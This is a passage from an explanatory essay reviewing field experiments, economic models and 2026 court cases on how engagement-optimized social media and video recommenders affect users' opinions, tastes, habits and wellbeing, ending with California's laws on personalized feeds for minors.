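|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Index of all policy and news opinions (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
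| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on engagement and on all the measures of policy and news opinions, but switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. In raw percentages, 25.2 percent of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

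People gave these answers in a survey, so the result can't simply reflect which posts X showed them to click. It is good evidence that the feed changed opinions, at least on one platform over seven weeks. The change was limited, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that views on current events are easier to move than party loyalty. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to test this reliably.

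The evidence that changed opinions raised engagement is much weaker. The algorithm changed people's opinions and their feeds at the same time. Posts in the algorithmic feeds had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological ones. That difference in popularity could explain the extra engagement even if nobody had changed their mind.

The experiment also doesn't show that X's system learned to make people more conservative. The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. In the algorithmic feeds, the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher, while posts from news organizations were less than half as common. A ranker could produce this pattern by predicting reactions to individual posts, without information about how they affect people's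 opinions. The platform owner's preferences may matter too, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its effects

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to the accounts people follow. Suppose Mina tries the algorithmic feed, sees some posts by a political activist and follows him. If she returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts she follows.

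The follow lists of 2,387 participants fit this explanation. Switching the algorithm on raised people's likelihood of following conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations, while switching it off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts they followed. The researchers also looked at what participants would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the study. Among people who began on that feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts by 9 percentage points, or 60 percent. This comparison is less certain than the survey results because relatively few people ran the browser extension.

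The case for persistence comes from comparing two different groups of people, since no participant was assigned to have the algorithm switched on and then off. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older on average, more likely to have a college education and more frequent users of X. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that people who choose their own feed may also differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

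If the explanation is right, part of the lasting effect is in Mina's account settings, so unfollowing the activist might undo some of it. An experiment that finds a lasting difference in what people see or do therefore needs further evidence to show that the people themselves have changed permanently.

### The null results from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). They moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Their feeds contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers found no significant change in issue polarization, affective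 polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Other experiments from the same collaboration had similar results. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, neither showing people less content from like-minded sources nor showing them fewer reshared posts changed their political attitudes.

These results are strong evidence that a few months without the usual ranking does not undo people's opinions, but weaker evidence that the ranking never affected them. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching off X's algorithm did not change attitudes either. Participants may have kept friends, pages and views they acquired with the algorithm's help. The changes in content could also have had opposing effects, since the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy material but, on Facebook, less incivility.

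In experiments, leaving a platform altogether has had some political effects. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. A 2020 deactivation study found a drop in net support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These studies compare using Facebook with not using it, so they can't isolate the effect of ranking.

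According to the same paper, earlier studies of YouTube and Google Search found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which personalization surrounds people with views they already hold. One of the YouTube studies, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), used bots to estimate the recommender's effect. Bots can show what YouTube would recommend after a given viewing history, so this kind of study can challenge the idea that the recommender pushes people toward extreme videos. But because bots have no opinions to change, it can't measure how the videos affect people who watch them.

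Results on filter bubbles are also hard to combine. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe the evidence as mixed and complain that almost every paper seems to use different definitions.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, Piccardi and colleagues ran a study on X that changed only one kind of content, whereas switching a whole algorithm changes many things at once. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the preprint.

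Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed and sent it to a server, where a large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The system classed posts with at least four of these features as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved all hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added more of them from other participants' feeds. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for seven. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

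The researchers measured feelings toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100 scale) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

All the effects on warmth and anger are statistically significant. The effects on warmth, but not those on emotions, were still present in the final survey. That survey came the day after the study ended, so the study can't show how long the effects on warmth last. Piccardi and colleagues liken the change in warmth to about three years of change in polarization in the United States. That comparison is rough, because the confidence interval for the effect of fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, or from under three months to almost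 six years on the same conversion.

This is direct evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about political opponents. It is consistent with the finding that switching on X's algorithm left affective polarization unchanged. The extension removed nearly all of one kind of post, whereas switching feeds changes the mix of news, entertainment and politics and may barely alter the amount of hostility. Participants in the extension study also needed feeds with at least 5 percent political content to qualify.

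The study found no significant effect on engagement, which counts somewhat against the idea that making people more hostile keeps them on the platform. Reshares rose from 0.52 to 1.07 percent of posts when people saw more hostile posts, and fell from 0.74 to 0.46 percent when they saw fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant with so few people. The study could easily have missed an effect that a company would care about, because large platforms act on far smaller differences than an experiment of this size can detect.

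On X, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but political posts as a whole got more than non-political posts. A ranker that optimizes engagement may therefore show more hostile posts simply because it shows more political posts.

### How exposure alone changes what people watch

The experiments on X used surveys. Companies have far more data on what people watch, but viewing depends on what an app offers as well as what people like. A large experiment at Netflix illustrates how much viewing can shift without any change in taste.

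*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers mostly from Netflix. They randomly assigned users to eight groups of about one million each for five weeks. In each group, they gave one category of titles, such as unscripted shows or films, more space in the recommendations and showed a random selection of other titles less often. Because assignment was random, the groups started with similar tastes.

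People's viewing changed with the recommendations, and the researchers used this to calculate *diversion ratios*. If a film loses 100 viewers when it is hidden and 30 of them watch a certain drama instead, the diversion ratio from the film to the drama is 0.3. Some of the lost viewers watch nothing on Netflix that day, so the researchers can also measure how much viewing Netflix loses when it hides something. All of these shifts can happen without anyone liking dramas more than before.

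The researchers then used the experiment to check a statistical model of viewing. The diversion ratios it predicted had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. According to the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it. For example, if she had a 0.1 percent chance of choosing a documentary on a given day, recommending it on her homepage would raise that chance to 0.3 percent.

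Even so, exposure by itself accounts for little of the difference in viewing. The users to whom Netflix recommends a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't see it recommended. The model attributes 51.3 percent of that difference to the targeted users' existing interest in the title, and 41.9 percent to targeting, because a recommendation has more effect on those users than on an average one. Exposure by itself accounts for the remaining 6.8 percent.

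According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommender with one that shows everyone the most popular titles would reduce engagement by an estimated 12 percent, and recommending titles at random would reduce it by an estimated 16 percent. This supports zdgroff's point that a recommender can gain a lot by finding what people already like, since gains of this size can be explained without any change in people's tastes.

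But the model doesn't identify where viewers' existing interest came from. It infers each person's current preferences from what she has watched, some of which Netflix recommended. If a year of recommended crime series has given Mina a taste for the genre, the model classifies her as already interested in it.

### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

A campaign to get users of a Chinese short-video platform to go to bed shows how difficult these effects are to separate. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The platform, which has more than 400 million daily users, ran it for a week in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. The platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of users,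 and stopped the boost for each user after one reminder.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treated users spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more time overall. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected if the boost worked as designed.

Only 18.5 percent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group, so the effect on those it reached must have been larger. Among people who received a reminder because of the campaign, the paper estimates that late-night use rose by 92.85 percent. The baseline for this percentage is an average that includes people who never used the app at night, about a third of the sample, so the increase relative to the recipients' own usual late-night use was probably smaller.

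After the campaign ended, overall use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. They argue that some users already liked celebrity videos more than it had estimated, but it rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could have corrected the error. The campaign made it show them these videos, and it adjusted their feeds when they responded.

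The mix of recommended videos changed in a way that fits this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, videos about games made up a 3.9 percent larger share of recommendations for treated users than for the control group, and videos about books made up a 2.4 percent smaller share. Categories that often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans before the experiment tended to gain the most.

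The researchers also tested whether the reminders had acted as advertisements and made people want more celebrity content. They divided the number of videos people played in each category by the number the app recommended. If the reminders had increased the appetite for celebrities, this rate should have risen most in celebrity-related categories. It rose in almost all categories, and the increase was not significantly related to how closely a category was associated with celebrities. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category.

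Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 percent in the weeks after the campaign, far less than games. The explanation also predicts the largest changes among users who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender was least certain about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

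The timing also has another possible explanation. If the recommender had learned what people like, their feeds should have seemed better to them at noon as well as at 2 a.m., yet the late-night effect outlasted the effect on overall use. Some people may have got into the habit of staying up. Alternatively, the recommender may have learned what people like to watch late at night, because its scores take the time of day into account. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude a general increase in people's attachment to the app, but they consider it unlikely, partly because the campaign didn't affect how much people watched live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control.

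The experiment provides clear evidence that a tiny intervention can increase engagement for weeks, but not that it changed users' tastes. It also suggests another way a recommender could reach the accuracy Russell had in mind. After the campaign, people played a larger share of what the app recommended, so its choices had in one sense become more accurate. If the researchers are right, this happened because the recommender had more information about its users, not because the users had changed.

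### Changing a taste or discovering it

Suppose Mina watches many more celebrity videos after such a campaign. The log looks the same whether her taste changed, she discovered a taste she already had, or the recommender detected that existing taste.

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people infer what they like from what they have consumed. In the model, people's estimates of their own tastes can change a great deal while their underlying preferences remain fixed.

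If every guitar lesson in Mina's feed features the same funny teacher, she can't tell whether she enjoys the guitar or the jokes. When the app shows her a lesson by a dull teacher, she may conclude that she doesn't like the guitar. An observer would see a change of taste, although she has only learned more about the taste she already had. The paper shows that this kind of correlated exposure can produce shifting and inconsistent evaluations in people who learn rationally, a pattern psychologists often associate with preferences constructed on the spot.

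According to the model, people learn most when they experience each good separately, without its effects mixing with those of others. Anyone who controls what people see can therefore help them discover their tastes or keep them mistaken. So a feed that changes only what people believe about their preferences can still be a concern. If the app never shows Mina a guitar lesson without jokes, she may misjudge her own interests indefinitely.

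To test whether feeds change people's tastes or only help them discover fixed ones, researchers can give groups different feeds and then move everyone to the same one. The test can separate these explanations only if the shared feed is varied and lasts long enough for people to learn from it. If the earlier feeds only helped people discover fixed tastes, the groups should then become similar. Convergence would not be conclusive, because a real change could also wear off.

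Neither of the large field experiments used this design. Participants on X stayed on different feeds until the final survey. On the Chinese platform, users went back to a recommender that had already adapted to their responses during the campaign, so the treated and control groups continued to see different videos.

### Ratings and skips as measures of taste

In a laboratory, researchers can ask people how much they enjoyed something immediately after watching it. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three experiments, two of them with television programmes, on how a system's predictions affect people's preferences at the time of consumption. It studies *anchoring*, the tendency of people's judgements to drift toward a number they have already seen. If an app predicts that Mina will give a programme 4.5 stars, she may rate it higher than if it had predicted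 2.5.

Later work from this line of research takes the influence as established and examines its sources. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, describe earlier studies as showing that recommendations significantly influence people's ratings and economic behaviour. In a further laboratory experiment, reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the group found that showing predictions as graphics produced less bias than showing them as numbers, though no design eliminated it. Part of the bias arose because the prediction and the user's rating were on compatible scales.

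That last result suggests that seeing a predicted rating can change the rating people give more than it changes their enjoyment. The experiments are therefore better evidence about ratings than about tastes. They also apply more to shops and film sites than to social media feeds, which usually don't tell users how much they are expected to like a post.

Still, anchoring would make users look more predictable, which is what Russell claims feeds do. Suppose Mina would have given a programme 3 stars, but the app predicts 4 and the prediction pulls her rating up to 3.4. The measured error falls from 1 star to 0.6, although the app's model hasn't improved. This auto-induced distributional shift happens as soon as the app displays its predictions, even if the recommender has learned nothing about influencing people.

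Users' behaviour can also mislead when they are trying to influence the recommender. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* reports an experiment showing that people adjust what they do according to how they think a recommender works. For instance, a Spotify listener might skip a song she likes because she doesn't want her recommendations to fill up with similar ones. An engineer who ignored this would read the skips in the log as declining interest in that kind of music, when the listener was trying to change what the system recommends.

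### Testing whether reward is the cause

The experiments on X support Russell's claim that feeds can change people, at least in their opinions on current affairs and their feelings about political opponents. They provide little evidence on whether training rewards cause such changes, because none of them varied those rewards. Gauthier's team compared a trained ranker with a chronological list, and Piccardi's team chose in advance which posts to move.

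Kuaishou and Pinterest have run tests that vary the reward or the horizon, but their published results cover app use, retention and similar metrics. They don't include opinion surveys or tests of whether the two groups of users came to want different things.

A company could combine the two kinds of experiment by randomly assigning people to rankers that are identical except that one learns only from immediate reactions and the other is also rewarded for later visits. After several months, it would survey both groups and show them the same varied selection of posts or videos. If the ranker with the longer horizon had changed people more, the company would still need to check that greater accuracy didn't explain the difference. Farquhar and colleagues made a closely related comparison using simulated readers.

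Russell's claim about predictability needs a separate test. The company could show both groups a small number of randomly chosen items, then train the same prediction model separately on each group's reactions. The items need to be random because a recommender that knows Mina well will mostly show her items she will react to predictably. If the group with the longer-horizon ranker were easier to predict even on random items, that would suggest the ranker had made people more predictable. To test whether it had learned to do so because predictable people are more profitable, engineers would need to remove that reward and see whether the effect persisted.

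## Where engagement and people's interests come apart

A feed can serve people badly without changing what they want. A user may want to learn the guitar as much as ever and still watch videos of celebrity quarrels until one in the morning. A recommender that learns from her viewing history will offer her more of those videos the next evening.

Engagement is a *proxy*, a quantity that a company measures in place of one it can't measure. It can mislead a company even if the company only wants to please its users and its recommender has never learned to shift anyone's tastes.

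### A guest and a bowl of potato chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine.

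In their model, a user looks at items one after another, and two parts of her mind share control. The impulsive part, "system 1", reacts only to the item in front of her. If the item appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the decision passes to "system 2", which thinks ahead. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe the situation:

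- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while she still wants more.
- W is the value of what she could have done with the time instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. The paper calls this *moreishness*, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v̄ − W to her. In the second phase she gets nothing of value but keeps watching for as long as each item appeals to system 1. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives

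benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away and both are zero. The table shows what happens when v̄ is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and the platform makes its content increasingly moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
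| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 makes sessions 80 percent longer and cuts the benefit by 80 percent. Sessions are longest at the point where she gets no benefit at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the platform varies only moreishness. Just beyond that point she quits, so engineers would see engagement rise with every change until it suddenly collapsed.

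Sessions can also reach nine items because the content got better. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 8/9, system 2 wants nine items on average and the benefit is 9. An A/B test that measured session length would score this version the same as the one with a benefit of 1. A well-meaning outsider's browser plug-in that re-ranked Mina's feed using only her past behaviour would have the same difficulty, because it would also favour whatever kept her there longest.

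In practice, items that make people want more are often more enjoyable too. If the value of each item in the example rises from 2 to 2 + p, the benefit at first grows with engagement, from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when sessions average 6.2 items, then falls to zero at about 14.5 items. Engagement is a good guide to benefit only up to that peak, and the company can't tell from session lengths whether it has passed it.

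Return visits contain some information that minutes of use don't, because in this model system 2 decides whether to open the app. But a visit only shows that the expected benefit is not negative. At p = 0.8 the user still comes back, even though she gets only a fifth of the benefit she once got.

The model also assumes, as some philosophers would dispute, that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, and it gives no weight to whatever system 1 enjoys. If Mina finds the quarrels a pleasant rest but is embarrassed to admit it, the formula understates what she gets from them.

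### Experiments on habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both habit and lack of self-control in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. Use fell by nearly an hour a day and remained lower in the weeks after the payments stopped. The researchers concluded that use is habit-forming, because it should have returned to its old level at once if it depended only on how much people liked the apps.

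Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own future app use, with no payment for using it. They cut their use by about 20 minutes a day. People who always do what they plan have no reason to restrict themselves in advance, so the result suggests many participants expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues attribute 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems. That figure depends on the model's prediction of how people would behave with full self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues cite supporting evidence from other experiments, in which people whom researchers induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

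Return visits are a weaker measure of what people want when they come from habit. The model assumes that people make a considered decision to open the app. But if someone opens it because they always do so on the bus, the visit is closer to an impulse, like eating the next chip. A company that selects its recommender by retention will therefore favor recommenders that build habits as well as ones that satisfy people.

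### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of whether Twitter, now X, showed people what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants what emotions each tweet expressed and provoked, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

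The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations. The researchers asked about partisanship, hostility and the two political sides only when a participant had marked a tweet as political.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
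| Hostility toward a political opponent | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The last row is the most relevant to whether engagement is a good proxy for people's interests. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's ranking chose to those in a chronological list, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's A/B tests had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

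The researchers expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies choose rankers partly by retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers reported more happiness but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, so selecting for retention evidently hadn't removed the anger.

The comparison with a chronological list controls for the accounts people follow. Without this control, a feed full of angry posts might only reflect people's choice to follow angry authors. But the control is incomplete because a recommender also influences whom people follow, as the later experiment on X suggests.

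Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want to, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained more happiness than Twitter's and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

The new feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because people had voted down attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents remained about as common. Participants' views of their own side did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets by favoring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side.

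This part of the study was exploratory, and the pool of tweets was tiny. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them, so the pool may have included few civil posts by political opponents that participants would have welcomed. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. They rated each tweet immediately after reading it, so the results show how tweets made them feel at that moment, not a lasting change in their opinions.

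### When people click for the algorithm's benefit

People can also like or skip things strategically. For example, a listener might skip a song she enjoys to keep similar ones out of her recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) uses an online experiment to test whether people form beliefs about how an algorithm uses their behaviour, and whether they act on those beliefs to get better recommendations later.

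Participants listened to songs on a music player built for the study. Those told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons nearly twice as often as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms.

Strategic clicks complicate the two-system model. They are deliberate, so some of the behavior platforms record already reflects what people want from their feeds, but these clicks don't reliably show what people think of the items.

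People also change their strategic behaviour when the platform changes. If users learn that replies count heavily, some will stop arguing with posts they dislike, and a reply will no longer indicate the same thing as in the old logs. If engineers measure a signal's value and then change its weight, the measurement may therefore no longer hold.

### Attempts to choose a better target

Platforms could instead ask people what they want, but Milli and colleagues note that few users answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Companies therefore need a way to use those few answers to estimate what everyone else wants.

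One way is to use the answers to reinterpret behaviour. Suppose surveys show that people who finish a guitar lesson usually want more lessons, while people who finish a video of a quarrel often don't want more like it. A model trained on these answers can treat finishing the lesson as stronger evidence of value than finishing the quarrel video, even for people who never took the survey. Some of the audit's researchers had earlier developed a method of this kind, which counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and predicts stated preferences. Agarwal and colleagues instead use the timing of return visits to estimate whether recommendations served users' considered preferences.

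Such models still base their predictions on behaviour, so a recommender that optimizes those predictions can exploit their errors, as Kuaishou found with its predicted preference score. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them, and some respondents will claim to prefer documentaries to quarrels because that answer sounds better.

Ranking posts by people's considered answers about what they want doesn't guarantee a better feed for society. In an earlier study of Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference showed people more posts from their own political group than ranking by engagement did. People's preference for their own political side seems to be partly deliberate, so asking them to reflect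 doesn't remove it.

In January 2018, Facebook announced a new target for its News Feed, which would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family, over passive viewing. The company cited research linking active use with well-being. In practice, the new target was a weighted count of users' actions. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, an early version gave a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30.

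People comment at length on posts that annoy them as well as on family photos. The *Journal* reported that Facebook's own researchers found the change was rewarding outrage, and that publishers and political parties were adapting their posts accordingly. Staff proposed fixes, and the company adopted some for political and health content. The *Journal* also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted extending one fix more widely because it might reduce interactions. Facebook responded that partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change had not caused them.

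The documents are good evidence that Facebook's staff saw a conflict between the metric and its purpose. They are weaker evidence of how much the change affected society, because politics was also shifting at the time and publishers' responses to the change would have reached users in any control group too. The new target had the same weakness as the old one, since it still measured reactions and did not distinguish conversations people valued from ones they regretted.

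Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies don't need a perfect measure of welfare to serve users better. Even a small amount of extra data could show whether a type of content is more like chips or more like salad, and so how far to trust engagement as a sign of its value to users. The same reasoning applies to design features such as autoplay, which may do little harm between guitar lessons but a lot between videos of people quarreling.

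### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a user, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley, said that she got hooked on YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages.

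Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A claim about design avoids that protection only if the harm didn't come from the posts.

In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' design choices and noted that the jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she found "substantial evidence that Plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram", regardless of its content.

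Separating a design feature's effect from that of the content is harder in theory than in court. In the two-system model, the effect of a feature such as autoplay depends on the content around it, and infinite scroll would hook no one if nobody wanted to watch the videos. Meta argues that the plaintiff's theory is an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. It filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too.

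Thousands of similar suits are pending. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed about 2,400 of them to proceed but did not decide how Section 230 applies (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The same month, Meta settled with a group of states over harm to young users. The settlement could total $17.1 billion according to New York's attorney general, or about $18 billion according to Meta (IBTimes UK, *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*). Meta made part of the money conditional on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures, but neither company joined.

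Under the settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, nighttime restrictions and the option of a feed without algorithmic ranking. The time limit restricts how much engagement the recommender can get, but the terms reported in the news don't change what its training rewards.

### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Many scientists reasonably object to the word "addiction". Neither of the main psychiatric manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes social media addiction as a diagnosis, though both recognize gambling disorder and the ICD-11 also recognizes gaming disorder. Clinical addiction normally requires impaired control and serious harm to the person's life, which is more than doing something often and wishing one did it less.

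In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) found that about 18 percent of the Instagram users they surveyed considered themselves at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction by clinical criteria. They argue that most heavy use is habit. Prompting people to think of their use as an addiction also made them feel less in control of it, so the label itself may do harm.

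Whether social media damages young people's health is a separate dispute. A 2023 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, and many studies can't show which causes which. Meta makes a related point, calling teen mental health "profoundly complex" and saying that nobody can link it to a single app.

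These objections don't refute the self-control findings. Allcott and colleagues used "addiction" in an economist's sense that combines habit with self-control problems, and their participants could use the apps more than they planned without having a disorder. Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness lacks some features of addiction, such as past consumption changing a person's physiology, and that online content doesn't necessarily belong in the same category as cigarettes.

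An average effect near zero also doesn't rule out severe harm to a few people. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies' negligence harmed one woman, Kaley, and a population average can't settle that. The verdict doesn't show how common such harm is. Nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without the apps, so jurors had to infer it from testimony, whereas an experiment would compare randomly assigned groups.

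### Rules for personalized feeds

California has tried to regulate feeds without waiting for proof that they harmed a particular person. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) requires parental consent before a platform can give a minor a personalized feed based on past behaviour. On August 5, 2026, federal judge Edward Davila declined to block key parts of the law. Meta, Google and TikTok had argued that arranging posts is a form of speech, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects platforms' choices about moderating content.

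Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that Davila distinguished moderation from personalization. A platform that bans posts promoting self-harm makes a value judgement, whereas one that shows someone cat videos does so because a model predicts that she will watch them, and its managers don't need an opinion about cats. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

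The comparison to a mirror fits a model that predicts clicks, but it leaves out the staff who decide which reactions count and how much weight each one gets. Changing a weight can reverse the order of two posts. The Twitter audit also suggests that the feed reflects what people react to more accurately than what they say they want to see. Neither point settles the constitutional question, because a company can make choices about a ranking formula without expressing a message through the feed.

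In September the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and two other organizations filed a brief arguing that California's SB 976 violates teenagers' own First Amendment rights. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, explains that the law requires teenagers to get a parent's permission before they can see recommended posts from other people.

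Davila refused a further request to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September, MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported that the companies had taken their request to the appeals court. The Ninth Circuit will probably hear arguments in the spring of 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

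A second California law, AB 1709, goes further. Starting January 1, 2027, it bars platforms from giving users under 16 personalized feeds or autoplay, even with a parent's consent. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on November 4. TikTok argues that the law would prevent a parent from choosing to allow a feed of musicians and science teachers with a 30-minute daily limit. On December 3 the state told a federal judge that it would not voluntarily delay enforcement, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*.

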